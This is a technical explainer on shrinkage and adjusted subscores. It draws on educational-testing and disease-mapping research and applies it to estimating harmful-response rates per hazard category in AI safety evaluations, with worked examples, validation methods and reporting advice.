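Two school tests prompted researchers in educational testing to debate whether adjusted scores lose *validity*, meaning they no longer support the conclusions people draw from them.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2009), in *Providing Subscale Scores for Diagnostic Information*, compared several adjustments on an eighth-grade mathematics test with four category scores. The adjustments made the scores more precise, but the adjusted scores were so highly correlated that the researchers suspected they no longer measured the same thing as the raw scores. Skorupski and Carvajal (2010) found correlations of at least .97 between the four augmented scores on a large statewide test. Another method, which combines each category score with a prediction from a one-ability model of the whole test, produced correlations of 1.00. With correlations this high,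 an examinee has nearly the same rank in every category, so the scores give little indication of which subject needs work. Skorupski and Carvajal concluded that augmentation improves reliability but may reduce validity.

Sinharay, Haberman and Wainer (2011), in *Do Adjusted Subscores Lack Validity?*, replied that the critics were blaming the adjustment for a fault in the tests. After correction for noise, the raw category scores correlated with one another between .96 and 1.03 on the mathematics test (sampling error can push such estimates above 1) and .94 on average on the statewide test. No category score on either test, raw or adjusted, added information beyond the total score, so none should have been reported.

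Brennan objects to these adjustments on other grounds but agrees about such tests. If all the items measure the same ability, the score on any subset reflects only that ability and noise.

Sinharay, Haberman and Wainer also gave examples where the categories were more distinct. On a Swedish admission test, augmentation raised the average correlation between category scores from .55 to .79, but some pairs still had correlations as low as .58. They expect some increase in every case because the adjusted scores all include information from the same total.

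Their most direct evidence came from a 200-item achievement test with three categories. They split it into two similar halves and used the scores on one half to predict the raw category scores on the other. For one category, the raw score correlated .85 with the raw score on the other half, and the augmented score correlated .88. The augmented score had the higher correlation in all three categories. The augmented profiles of five randomly chosen examinees were flatter than their raw profiles, but they still had different shapes, and some crossed.

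This answers the claim that augmented scores must measure something else, at least for that test. It is weaker evidence about hazard categories of 10 or 20 prompts, because each half of the test had about 33 items per category and the raw scores were already quite reliable. A correlation over all examinees also can't show what happened to the few whose weaknesses were unusual. An adjustment can predict new scores better for the group and still hide the one category that breaks a limit. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since Haberman and Wainer had helped develop the methods they were defending, and the testing company that employed Sinharay and Haberman funded their work.

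The critics' main evidence, a high correlation between adjusted scores, doesn't show that the true scores are nearly the same. Suppose the true scores in the developer's twelve categories correlate at .8 across models. The raw scores would correlate at only .29 because of noise, but the augmented scores would correlate at about .97, as high as in the statewide test. The true scores would still differ in ways a safety evaluator might need to know about. An evaluator should therefore judge how distinct the categories are from correlations corrected for noise, rather than from correlations between raw or adjusted scores.

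Comparing the scores with an outside measure would help both sides. Sinharay, Haberman and Wainer accept that an adjusted score would deserve criticism if it predicted a relevant outcome worse than the raw score or the total did. There was little evidence either way. In their guide to subscores, Sinharay and colleagues said they knew of only one study that linked category scores to an outside measure. It found that scores on a graduate psychology exam were related to the courses people had taken in the matching areas.

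Haberman (2008) shows in *Subscores and Validity* that the gain such a study could find is also limited. Using a category score alongside the total to predict an outside measure can raise the share of variance explained by at most the reliability of the part of the category score that the total doesn't predict. With the developer's twelve categories and a true correlation of .8, that reliability is .10, so the fraud score could explain at most another 10% of the variance in, for example, fraud-related harm after release. At a correlation of .3, the limit would be 28%.

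An outside measure for AI safety would also have to match the purpose of the test. OpenAI builds its main safety test sets from difficult conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A score that predicts error rates in ordinary use well might still miss the failures that such a test is supposed to find.

Some of the disagreement is about whether people will accept a reading score that depends partly on a speaking score. Sinharay, Haberman and Wainer admit that readers may dislike this, but argue that it is reasonable when the skills are related. They compare it to car insurance, where the price depends on a driver's education and marital status as well as their driving record. An insurer can be wrong about some drivers as long as its prices are right on average, but a developer who has promised to keep every hazard category below a limit can't offset a failure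 on self-harm with a good estimate for fraud.

### Bias for an individual category

Brennan objects that when the same person takes a test many times, the average of the raw scores approaches that person's true score, but the average of the adjusted scores doesn't. Adjustment lowers high scores and raises low ones every time, so a person far from the group average gets a score that is wrong in the same direction on each test. Brennan adds that adjustment assumes a straight-line relationship between true and observed scores, which his own approach doesn't require. He doesn't consider Haberman's or Wainer's methods wrong in themselves.

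In the running example, if a category had a true rate of 25% and the developer tested it on a thousand fresh sets of 20 prompts, the adjusted scores would still average 11 points too low.

A defender of shrinkage can answer that raw scores are biased in another sense. If the assumed distribution is right, categories that score 25% have true rates that average about 14%, so their raw scores are too high on average. This bias matters to anyone who wants accurate estimates across many categories, and shrinkage lowers the average error by correcting it.

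A promise that no category exceeds 20% is different, because one category with a true rate of 25% breaks it. The test has to detect that category, and the raw alarm does so far more often than the adjusted one. Brennan's objection is therefore stronger for safety limits than for general estimates of a model's profile.

His point also affects how evaluators combine results. Suppose the developer tests the 25% category in five rounds, each with 20 new prompts. Adjusting each round separately and averaging the five scores gives about 13.9%. Pooling the 100 responses first raises the weight to .64, and a single adjustment then gives about 19.6%. An evaluator who keeps only the adjusted scores can't pool the responses without also knowing the weights and averages used in the adjustments, so the raw counts are needed for every round.

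## Methods that keep exceptional categories visible

Several methods offer the developer in the running example a compromise between a noisy 25% and a heavily shrunken 13.9%. Most of them slightly increase error in typical categories to reduce it in an unusual one.

### Limiting how far a score can move

In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed a cap on the adjustment, called *limited translation*. The evaluator shrinks each score as usual, but never moves it more than D standard errors from the raw score. For a category above the model's average, the rule is

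adjusted score = the larger of (shrunken score) and (raw score − D × standard error)

and for a category below the average it works the same way in reverse. In the running example the standard error is 6.7 points, so with D = 1 the raw 25% becomes 18.3%. That standard error comes from the model's average rate of 10%. The category's own rate would give a standard error of 9.7 points and an adjusted score of 15.3%, so an evaluator needs to state which one the cap uses.

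*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the problem that the cap addresses by simulating ten scores, one with a true value far from the rest. Over 1,000 simulations, shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the other nine estimates, but it nearly doubled the error of the outlying one, from 1.08 to 2.04. The chapter then applies a cap of one standard error to 1970 batting averages. This raises the prediction for Roberto Clemente from .294 to .334, much closer to the .346 he went on to hit, while losing only about 10% of the overall gain from shrinkage.

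In the running example, a cap of one standard error also reduces the gain by about 10% if the true rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows how the cap changes the error for a typical and an exceptional category.

| Estimate | Typical error at a true rate of 10% (points) | Typical error at a true rate of 25% (points) | Harmful responses in 20 needed to reach 20% |
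|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 6.7 | 9.7 | 4 |
| Shrinkage | 1.8 | 11.4 | 10 |
| Shrinkage with a cap of one standard error | 2.8 | 9.9 | 6 |

With the cap, a category at 25% reaches the 20% alarm 38% of the time, compared with 1% under full shrinkage. A category at 10% reaches the alarm 1% of the time with the cap. A cap of half a standard error would leave the developer's score at 21.6%, above the limit, but would lose about 36% of the gain.

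Limited translation suits a published table of scores because it requires no new statistical model and keeps every adjusted score within a stated distance of the raw result.

### Borrowing only when the scores agree

In *A Bayesian/IRT Index of Objective Performance*, Yen (1987) proposed an index for school tests that report a score for each learning objective. As Sinharay and colleagues describe it, an item response model with a single ability first predicts the test taker's score on an objective from their performance on the whole test. A chi-square test then compares the prediction with the raw score on that objective. The index is a weighted average of the two if they don't differ significantly, and the raw score if they do.

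The method is attractive for safety tests because a category whose results are clearly inconsistent with the rest keeps its own score. Yen checked the method by splitting a test into halves and found its intervals accurate enough to be useful. *A Bayesian/IRT Index of Objective Performance for Tests with Mixed Item Types* (Yen, Sykes and colleagues, 1997) extended it to tests that combine several kinds of item.

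A developer with one model could use a simpler version, with the model's average as the prediction. For 5 harmful responses in 20, the test statistic is

(0.25 − 0.10)² / 0.0045 = 5.0

With 5 harmful responses out of 20, the test statistic is above 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level, so the score stays at 25%. With 4, the statistic is 2.2, and the score shrinks from 20% to 12.6%. One response or one grading mistake therefore changes the reported score by more than 12 points.

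The check also misses many real exceptions when a category is small. A category with a true rate of 25% produces 5 or more harmful responses in 20 only 59% of the time, so the index would shrink it in the other 41% of evaluations. Correcting for checking twelve categories raises the cut-off for the statistic to about 8.2, which requires 6 harmful responses, and the check then misses the category 62% of the time. With ten prompts and no correction, an exact test requires 4 harmful responses and misses the category 78% of the time. A lack of significant disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a category resembles the others, but the index still borrows from them on that basis.

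Sinharay and colleagues also point out that a single-ability model may predict category scores poorly when a test measures several abilities, which is when category scores are most likely to be worth reporting. In one comparison they cite, Yen's index was less accurate overall than augmentation and multidimensional models. The index is best suited to categories with enough items for the check to detect a difference that matters, but those categories need the least adjustment.

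### Heavy-tailed priors

Ordinary shrinkage assumes that true category rates follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, explain that under this assumption and squared-error loss, shrinkage moves every score, including exceptional ones, the same fraction of the way to the average. Increasing the prior's variance doesn't solve the problem, because it also reduces the shrinkage of ordinary categories.

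A *heavy-tailed* prior gives extreme rates a higher probability, so the proportion can vary. With a *double exponential* (Laplace) prior, the adjustment can't exceed a fixed number of points, much as in limited translation. With a *Cauchy* prior, which has even heavier tails, the adjustment grows at first and then fades as the raw score moves farther from the average. The table applies both to the running example, using the normal approximation for the noise. The three priors have the same middle half, so they differ mainly in the probability they give to extreme rates.

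| Raw score | Normal prior | Double exponential prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.9% | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| 35% | 16.6% | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 38.4% | 47.5% |

A heavy-tailed prior greatly reduces how far a category scoring 50% is pulled toward the average, but it makes only a small difference for one scoring 25%. With 20 prompts, a score of 25% is close enough to the average that chance could plausibly explain it.

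The beta prior from the section on hierarchical models has the same limitation as the normal one. Even if all 20 responses were harmful, its estimate would be only 34%. A prior is *tail-robust* if the gap between the raw and adjusted values disappears as the raw value becomes extreme. *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (2019) shows that the standard gamma prior for counts is not tail-robust either, unless its scale can vary from one case to another.

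Pericchi and Perez tested the priors on the 18 batting averages. Replacing the normal prior with a Cauchy prior raised Clemente's prediction from .290 to .314 and lowered the mean squared error across all players by 5%. Two fully Bayesian versions lowered it by 7%. Only the 80% prediction intervals from the Cauchy models contained Clemente's later average.

This is limited evidence, since Efron and Morris chose Clemente for the dataset because he was exceptional. The Cauchy prior also made the predictions worse for Howard and Johnstone, two players who started the season well but didn't keep it up. The normal priors scored slightly better on standard measures for comparing models, so an evaluator who chose a prior by those measures alone could choose one that hides the exception.

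Results from medicine show that the assumption can matter a great deal. *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) compared priors for the differences between trial centres. Coverage was 30.6% with a normal prior, 91.7% with a Student-t prior (also heavy-tailed) and 97.2% with a double exponential prior. But Pericchi and Perez got their best results with Cauchy priors, so these results don't establish which heavy-tailed prior an evaluator should use.

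Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend such priors for clinical trials partly because researchers, regulators and monitoring boards all have to accept the analysis. A developer and an outside tester who disagree about how similar the hazard categories are would also need an analysis they both accept. With a Cauchy prior, their disagreement would have little effect on the estimate for a category whose results clearly conflict with the rest, though it could still matter at 25%.

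### Mixture priors

With a *mixture prior*, the developer explicitly assumes that there are two kinds of category. For example, 95% of categories might be ordinary, with rates that vary by 4 points around 10%, while the other 5% are exceptional and could have any rate from 0% to 100%. The developer then uses the results to calculate how likely each category is to be exceptional.

| Harmful responses in 20 | Probability that the category is exceptional | Adjusted rate |
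|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 28% | 22.1% |
| 10 | 94% | 48.1% |

A score of 5 of 20 barely raises the probability above the initial 5%, because that score is about equally likely in both kinds of category (4.3% and 4.8%). If the developer instead assumed that one category in five was exceptional, the adjusted rate would be 16.9%. The developer can't tell from twelve scores which share is right, so it has to estimate the share from earlier models or from what it knows about how it trained this one.

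With many more categories, evaluators could estimate the shape of the distribution from the data. Lockwood, Castellano and Shear (2018) do this for schools in *Flexible Bayesian Models for Inferences From Coarsened, Group-Level Achievement Data*. They divide the possible values into a fine grid and fit a smooth curve to the probabilities, so the distribution can have long tails or several peaks. They warn that assuming a normal distribution could distort the estimates when the true distribution is not normal.

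A mixture model is most useful when the developer has a specific reason to expect exceptions, such as training that targeted only some hazards. It also gives the probability that each category is exceptional, which readers can interpret.

### Pooling only similar categories

When a method uses results from other categories to adjust a subscore, the estimate depends on which categories it includes. A developer may have good reason to think that fraud resembles other forms of financial deception more than it resembles self-harm. The developer can then group similar categories and shrink each subscore toward its group's average, which avoids mixing hazards that have little in common.

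Suppose fraud, which had 5 harmful responses, is grouped with three categories that had 4, 2 and 2. The group's rate is 13 in 80, or 16.3%. If true rates within the group vary by 3 points, fraud's adjusted score is 17.3%. If fraud were instead grouped with the three categories that had one harmful response each, the group's rate would be 10% and fraud's adjusted score would be 12.5%. The choice of group changes fraud's score by almost 5 points without any new data about fraud.

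The developer has to choose the groups before seeing the scores. Grouping the four highest categories afterwards would give that group an average of 18.8% and fraud an adjusted score of 19.4%, even though chance could have produced all four high scores. Small groups also provide little information about how much their members differ, so with four categories in a group, the developer is mostly guessing at the spread unless they have results from earlier models.

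If a suite already has a meaningful hierarchy, smoothing along it, as in prediction-powered smoothing, has a similar effect and estimates from the data how much the groups differ. Fixed groups are the simpler choice if the hazards fall into a few obviously different types, but they don't protect a category that is an exception within its own group.

### Restoring the spread and the ranks

The statisticians Thomas Louis and Malay Ghosh developed *constrained Bayes* estimates to correct the compressed spread of adjusted scores. The method moves the scores away from their average until their spread matches the estimated spread of the true rates.

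When all categories have the same number of prompts, shrinkage multiplies the true spread by √w, where w is the shrinkage weight. Dividing by √w restores the spread, which leaves

adjusted score = average + √w × (raw score − average)

In the running example, the weight on the raw score is √w = .51 instead of w = .26, and the raw score of 25% becomes 17.7%. The typical error across all categories rises from 3.4 to 4.0 points, still well below the 6.7 points for raw scores. For a category with a true rate of 25%, the typical error is 8.8 points, lower than with either raw or fully shrunken scores. Its score is still about 7 points too low on average, and it needs 6 harmful responses to reach the 20% alarm.

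In *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, Shen and Louis (1998) developed a single set of estimates intended to perform well for individual values, the overall distribution and ranks. No set can be the best for all three, so their *triple-goal* estimates are a compromise. The method first estimates the distribution of the true rates by averaging the posterior distributions of all the categories. It then orders the categories by expected rank and gives each one the value at the matching position in that distribution.

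With the developer's twelve counts, the category at 5 in 20 ranks highest and gets the value at about the 96th percentile, or 16.9%. This figure estimates the highest of the twelve true rates. It is a less accurate estimate of this category's own rate, since the category may not be the worst. The category with 4 harmful responses could easily have a higher true rate, but it ranks second and gets a lower value.

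When categories have different sizes, expected ranks are more useful than the order of the adjusted scores. Heavy shrinkage can put a ten-prompt category in the middle of the table just because its result is uncertain. Expected ranks account for that uncertainty, but they can't make the order reliable when there is little data.

Both methods suit readers who want to know how uneven a model's performance is, or how many categories are likely to be above 15%. Lockwood and colleagues had a similar purpose in mind for published school results, which researchers may later use in unpredictable ways. Lockwood's R function *triple_goal* returns both kinds of estimate along with the ordinary posterior means. An evaluator who publishes more than one set of estimates should explain what each is for, because readers may otherwise choose the figure they prefer.

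### The probability of exceeding a limit

A developer with a 20% limit can calculate the probability that the true rate is above it, instead of finding the best single estimate. Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, list this as a separate goal from ranking and identifying poor performers. They call true values above a threshold *exceedances*.

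The probability depends on both the estimate and its uncertainty, so it differs between a category at 15% with 20 prompts and one at 15% with 2,000. The developer can set the probability that triggers an investigation based on how serious each kind of mistake is, as in the earlier alarm calculation.

The result still depends on the prior. If the developer considers the category alone and treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, 5 harmful responses in 20 give a probability of about .77 that the true rate is above 20%. Under the normal shrinkage model, which assumes that rates vary by 4 points around 10%, the probability is about .04. The beta-binomial model assumes the same average and spread, and gives .08. With the mixture prior above, the probability is about .12.

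The .77 also depends on the prior. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely starts with a probability of .80 that the rate is above 20%, so the result lowered that probability slightly. Few developers would start with a probability that high for a model they had trained to refuse harmful requests.

More prompts reduce the disagreement. The next table assumes that 25% of the responses are harmful at every size.

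| Prompts in the category | Probability above 20%, category alone | Probability above 20%, beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | .77 | .08 |
| 100 | .90 | .44 |
| 200 | .96 | .75 |

With 20 prompts, the choice of prior determines whether the developer is almost sure that the category is within the limit or fairly sure that it isn't. With 200, the category is probably over the limit under both priors. A developer should therefore calculate the probability under at least two defensible priors. If the priors lead to different decisions, the evaluation has too few items in that category to support either decision.

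### Keeping a critical category out of the pool

When a missed violation in a hazard category could do serious harm, the most dependable choice is to leave that category's score unadjusted and write more prompts for it. The result then doesn't depend on assumptions about the other categories, and the developer can report the raw count with an exact interval.

The extra prompts are necessary because leaving a 20-prompt category out of the pool only makes its score as noisy as it was before pooling. With 20 prompts, even one harmful response puts the exact 95% upper bound above 20%. With 100 prompts, the bound stays below 20% with up to 13 harmful responses. A category with a true rate of 10% would meet that limit about 88% of the time, and one with a true rate of 25% would meet it less than 1% of the time. The developer therefore needs to write 80 more prompts that are as varied as the first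 20.

The developer should decide which categories to exclude before seeing the results, based on the severity of the hazard. Excluding categories only after they scored badly would mean reporting raw scores that chance had probably raised. Excluding them only when the raw score looked good would be worse, because the developer could then choose the more favourable figure each time.

Exclusion also changes the scores of the categories that remain. Without the category at 5 in 20, the other eleven average 8.6%, and the estimated standard deviation of their true rates falls from 3.8 points to about 1. Their shrinkage weight is then only about .02, so a category with 4 harmful responses in 20 would get an adjusted score of 8.9%. If any of those eleven hazards is also severe, it needs its own prompts and unadjusted score.

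## Checking and reporting adjusted scores

The developer in the running example can test any adjustment on results left out of it, even though nobody can compare the adjusted scores with the true category rates. If an adjusted score is closer than the raw score to the true rate, it should, on average, predict those results better.

### Predicting one half of the prompts from the other

In the simplest check, the developer randomly splits each category's 20 prompts into two halves of ten, calculates a raw and an adjusted score from the first half, and compares both with the raw score in the second. If three of fraud's five harmful responses fall in the first half, the raw prediction for the second half is 30%. With ten prompts the shrinkage weight is only .15, so the adjusted prediction is 10 + .15 × 20, or 13%. The second half has two harmful responses in ten, so the raw prediction is off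 by 10 points and the adjusted one by 7. The developer squares these errors and averages them over all twelve categories.

The misses overstate the real errors, because the second half is itself a noisy measure of the true rate. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the two sources of error add up:

apparent mean squared error = real mean squared error + noise variance of the held-out half

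The table shows what the developer could expect if the true rates vary by 4 points around 10%.

| Prediction for the second half | Apparent typical error (points) | Real typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score from the first half | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Adjusted score from the first half | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| The true rate itself | 9.5 | 0 |

Even a perfect prediction would seem to be off by 9.5 points. The noise adds the same amount to every method's mean squared error, so the better method still tends to have the smaller apparent error, but its advantage looks much smaller than it is. With these twelve categories, the adjusted scores would have the smaller apparent error in about nine evaluations out of ten.

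The developer can estimate the noise variance and subtract it, but twelve categories are too few for the result to be reliable. The adjusted scores have a true mean squared error of about .0014, while the corrected estimate would typically be off by about .0045 and would often be negative.

Near-duplicate prompts can also distort the check. If two wordings of one scenario fall in different halves, both halves share some of the same chance error, and the raw score appears to predict better than it would on unrelated prompts. Keeping all the wordings of a scenario in the same half avoids this but can introduce another bias. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, tried both kinds of split on simulated household surveys. Keeping clusters whole worked about as well as dividing them when samples were large, but it was more biased in small samples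 because the part left for fitting resembled the full sample less.

### Correcting the score for noise

Splitting in half also checks scores from only ten prompts, although the developer will publish scores from 20. *Cross-validation* reduces this mismatch. The developer divides each category's prompts into, say, five groups called folds, predicts each fold's score from the other four folds, and averages the squared errors. Each prediction then uses 16 prompts, but it is compared with a score from only four, so the noise is even larger.

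Kawano and colleagues derive a score that removes this noise in two steps. The first step deals with the luck of the split:

score after step 1 = average squared miss − variance of the raw scores across folds + 2 × covariance across folds between the raw score and the prediction

The covariance is usually negative. When one fold happens to get many harmful responses, the other four have fewer, so the prediction for that fold is low when the result is high. This makes the prediction errors too large, and the last term corrects for it.

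The second step deals with the luck of the whole sample. If the 20 fraud prompts happened to be easy to refuse, all five folds will tend to have low rates, and comparing them with one another can't reveal it. An estimate that stays close to the raw score will then seem accurate because it repeats the same error. The remaining bias is

d × (1 − 2ρ)

where d is the sampling variance of the full raw score and ρ is the covariance between the raw score and the estimate being tested, divided by d. The raw score has ρ = 1, so its error looks too small by d. An estimate that ignores the category's results has ρ = 0, so its error looks too large by d. The debiased score subtracts this bias:

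debiased score = score after step 1 − d + 2 × covariance of the raw score and the estimate

For simple shrinkage, that covariance is the shrinkage weight times d. The next table works through the expected scores for the running example and gives their square roots in percentage points.

| | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Real typical error with 16 prompts | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Plain cross-validation | 16.8 | 15.4 |
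| After step 1 only | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| After both steps | 7.5 | 4.0 |

Stopping after the first step would reverse the order, making the raw score look better than the adjusted score. The final figure for the adjusted score is slightly high because the formula uses the weight for 20 prompts, while the predictions used 16.

The first step comes from Dong and Li, who put an upper limit on the remaining bias instead of estimating it. They call a comparison inconclusive if the two scores differ by less than this limit. In the running example, the limit is about .014, but the real difference in mean squared error between raw and adjusted scores is only about .004, so the developer's comparison would almost always be inconclusive.

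The usual formula gives a category with no harmful responses a sampling variance of zero, so the second correction has no effect. In their benchmark study, Kawano and colleagues left a task type out of the error figures whenever all its sampled answers agreed, which excluded fewer than one of 34 task types on average. In a safety suite, the same rule would exclude more than a third of the categories with 20 prompts and a true harmful-response rate of 5%. Calculating d from the model's overall rate, as for the shrinkage weight, keeps these categories in.

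Dong and Li show why it is misleading to take the shortcut of hiding each category in turn and predicting it from the others. This test measures how well a method predicts a category it has never seen, whereas the developer has 20 results for each category and wants to know whether the method uses them well. If a method shrinks almost everything to the average, its predictions barely change when a category's data are removed, so the test barely penalizes it. In 50 simulated surveys of women's literacy in Zambia's ten provinces, the shortcut ranked a badly over-shrunk model above a sound one every time. Dong and Li's own score ranked them correctly every time, by more than its limit.

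### The test on PRISM conversations

Kawano and colleagues tested the debiased score on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 language model responses from 1 to 100. They treated each combination of 21 models and three conversation types as a category, for 63 in total, and estimated the average rating in each from 10% of the ratings, about 108 per category. They also had the other 90%, so they could calculate each method's actual error.

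They compared seven estimates: the raw score and six adjusted scores. The adjusted scores paired each of three methods with each of two sets of extra information. The methods were correcting for the sample, prediction-powered smoothing, and the same smoothing with a hierarchy of models and conversation types. The smaller set of information was a rating predicted by a language-model judge, and the larger set added facts about each response, such as its length.

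| Estimate | Debiased score from one sample | Real typical error over 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.90 | 2.51 |
| Corrected for the sample, judge | 2.75 | 2.42 |
| Corrected for the sample, judge and response facts | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| Smoothed, judge | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| Smoothed, judge and response facts | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Smoothed with hierarchy, judge | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Smoothed with hierarchy, judge and response facts | 1.72 | 1.72 |

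In this sample, the debiased score ranked all seven correctly but underestimated the winner's error, putting it at 1.09 when it was actually 1.53. The winner also used unusually predictive information, and a safety evaluator will rarely have anything comparable. One of the response facts was whether the user had picked that response over the alternatives, and users rated the responses they picked 81.7 on average, against 54.1 for the rest.

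Over 100 samples, the order was usually nearly right. The next table compares the debiased score with plain cross-validation and with two ways of splitting the same number of ratings into separate fitting and checking samples.

| Procedure | Real error of the estimate it selected | Rank correlation with the true order | Reported error divided by real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 | .89 | 1.07 |
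| Plain cross-validation | 1.53 | .88 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, 50% and 50% | 1.56 | .78 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, 80% and 20% | 1.68 | .62 | 3.54 |

Plain cross-validation selected methods just as well without the corrections, so an evaluator who only wants to choose between methods doesn't need them. The corrections matter for publishing the chosen method's error, which plain cross-validation overstated fourfold. Holding out 20% of the data for checking, a common practice in machine learning, did worst at selection. Every pairwise comparison of the seven estimates was inconclusive under Dong and Li's procedure.

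The developer's suite is a much harder case than the study's data. It has 12 categories, compared with 63 in the study, and 20 results per category, compared with 108. Its results are also mostly zeros, while the study's ratings were spread over a scale. The study weighted each category's error by its share of the conversations, so large categories had the most influence on which method had the lowest overall error. For a safety suite, it may be better to weight categories by severity.

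### Why the items have to be a random sample

All of these checks compare an estimate with held-out raw scores, on the assumption that those raw scores are right on average. That is true if the items are a random sample of the population the category represents. If the 20 fraud prompts came from an old dataset that models have learned to refuse, the rate will be too low in both halves. Each half will still predict the other well, so the developer will see no sign of a problem.

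Kawano and colleagues show that even weak selection can bias estimates. They drew samples from PRISM in which a response that the user had picked was about half as likely to appear as one the user had rejected, then analysed them as if they were random. Although the correlation between a response's rating and its chance of selection was only about .03, the estimates were biased, and collecting more ratings didn't help. The 95% intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time.

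The sample contained too many rejected responses, and the language-model judge's ratings couldn't be used to detect or correct this. Users' ratings differed by about 28 points between picked and rejected responses, but the judge's differed by only about 5.

Similar selection is common. Human graders often see a deployed system's conversations because somebody complained or an automatic filter flagged them. Some benchmarks use a small set of questions chosen for how well they predicted earlier models' total scores. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of these selection methods consistently beat a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones.

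Most sets of hazard prompts are not random samples, because there is no complete list of, for example, fraud requests to draw from. The developer can get closer to a random sample by having several people write a pool of perhaps 300 varied requests and drawing the test prompts from it at random. The checks then apply to that pool, but cross-validation cannot show whether the pool resembles what users will send.

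### Planting an exceptional category

Cross-validation finds the method with the lowest average error, but a method that shrinks heavily can have the lowest average error and still do badly on one category. Checking the cross-validation score for each category separately helps when there is a lot of data. Using a 2024 survey from Zambia, Dong and Li found that neither of two standard models was clearly better overall, but the one that shrank more was clearly worse in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy rates. That survey aimed to reach 13,625 households, over a thousand per province. With 20 prompts in a category, its cross-validation score would be far too noisy for such a comparison.

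The developer can instead create an exception and see whether the method finds it. The simulation has four steps:

1. Give eleven categories ordinary true rates and the twelfth a rate that would demand action, such as 25%.
2. Generate 20 random responses per category from those rates.
3. Run the whole adjustment again, including the estimates of the average and the shrinkage weight.
4. Apply the decision rule and record whether it finds the planted category and how many ordinary ones it flags.

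Repeating this a few thousand times gives the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

Epidemiologists have done this for maps of disease, where smoothing raises the same worry. *Spatial Epidemiology* describes a leukaemia map of the West Midlands of England in which raw rates varied more than threefold between small areas, but all the extremes disappeared after smoothing. In *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) simulated maps of 532 Yorkshire wards in which some areas had 1.5, 2 or 3 times the normal risk, then counted how often three smoothing models detected those areas.

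The smoothed estimates alone would have missed most of the planted areas. In areas where about 20 cases were expected and the true risk was double normal, the most widely used model estimated the risk at only 1.23 times normal on average. But a rule that flagged any area with at least an 80% probability of above-normal risk found these areas at least 75% of the time and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of ordinary areas. Replacing the model's normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one made little difference.

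The choice of rule matters just as much in the running example. The table gives the approximate chance of finding the planted category when the other eleven have a true rate of 10%.

| True rate of the planted category | Adjusted score of 20% or more, weight fixed at .26 | Adjusted score of 20% or more, weight estimated each time | Probability of exceeding 20% is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 21% | 59% |
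| 40% | 24% | 72% | 95% |
| 50% | 59% | 93% | 99% |

The last column uses the beta-binomial model with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 points. Its rule flags any category with at least 5 harmful responses, so it has a 38% chance of also flagging at least one of the eleven ordinary categories.

The two middle columns differ because a very high score increases the estimated between-category variance, which raises the weight. With the higher weight, seven harmful responses in 20 are usually enough to push the adjusted score above 20%, compared with ten when the weight is fixed. A simulation that skipped the third step would therefore misrepresent how the developer's method behaves.

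Richardson and colleagues favor a cautious method because false alarms about disease cause needless worry and expense. A developer testing for severe hazards may well prefer to miss fewer hazards and accept more false alarms, and the simulation shows how many false alarms that would produce.

### Coverage in each category

An evaluator should also check, for each category, how often the interval around an adjusted score contains the true rate. In the PRISM study, the average coverage of the 95% intervals was between 94.3% and 96.4% for all seven estimates, which doesn't rule out a complete failure in one of the 63 categories.

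If the model has already answered a large bank of items, the evaluator can draw many small samples from the bank and record the coverage for each category. A hundred samples are enough to measure each category's coverage to within about 4 points. Without a bank, the evaluator has to assume a set of true rates and calculate or simulate the coverage at each. The next table gives the coverage at each assumed rate for a category of 20 prompts, with the average fixed at 10% and the weight at .26.

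| True rate | Coverage of the raw score's Wilson interval | Coverage of the adjusted score's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | over 99% |
| 15% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 96% | 37% |
| 25% | 93% | 4% |

The adjusted interval works well up to about 15%, then fails abruptly at the developer's limit. Even a narrow interval from this method can't show that a category is under 20%.

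Kawano and colleagues found that smoothing narrowed the intervals most in the categories with the fewest ratings, from 15 points to 7 in the sparsest quarter. The researchers count this as an advantage because those categories also had the lowest satisfaction, so monitoring may matter most there. But the estimates for those categories also depend most on the model's assumptions, so evaluators should check their coverage first.

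### What to publish

A reader needs to be able to see what the adjustment did and undo it if necessary. For the fraud category, the developer's table could contain this row:

| Category | Harmful responses | Raw score (95% interval) | Adjusted score (95% interval) | Shrinkage weight | Pooled with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5 of 20 | 25% (11% to 47%) | 13.9% (7% to 21%) | .26 | This model's twelve hazard categories, average 10% |

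A note under the table should explain where the weight came from. The weight here is based on the assumption that true rates vary by 4 points between categories. That figure is very uncertain, and the interval of 7% to 21% doesn't account for that uncertainty. The note should also give the detection rate for a planted category at 25% and describe how the developer chose the prompts, how many times each one ran, and who or what graded the responses.

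The developer should decide in advance which number to use for each purpose:

- For the 20% limit, use the raw count and its interval. Fraud is over the limit and needs more prompts, and the adjusted 13.9% doesn't clear it.
- To forecast harmful responses to similar requests, use the adjusted score, which suggests about 139 in 1,000.
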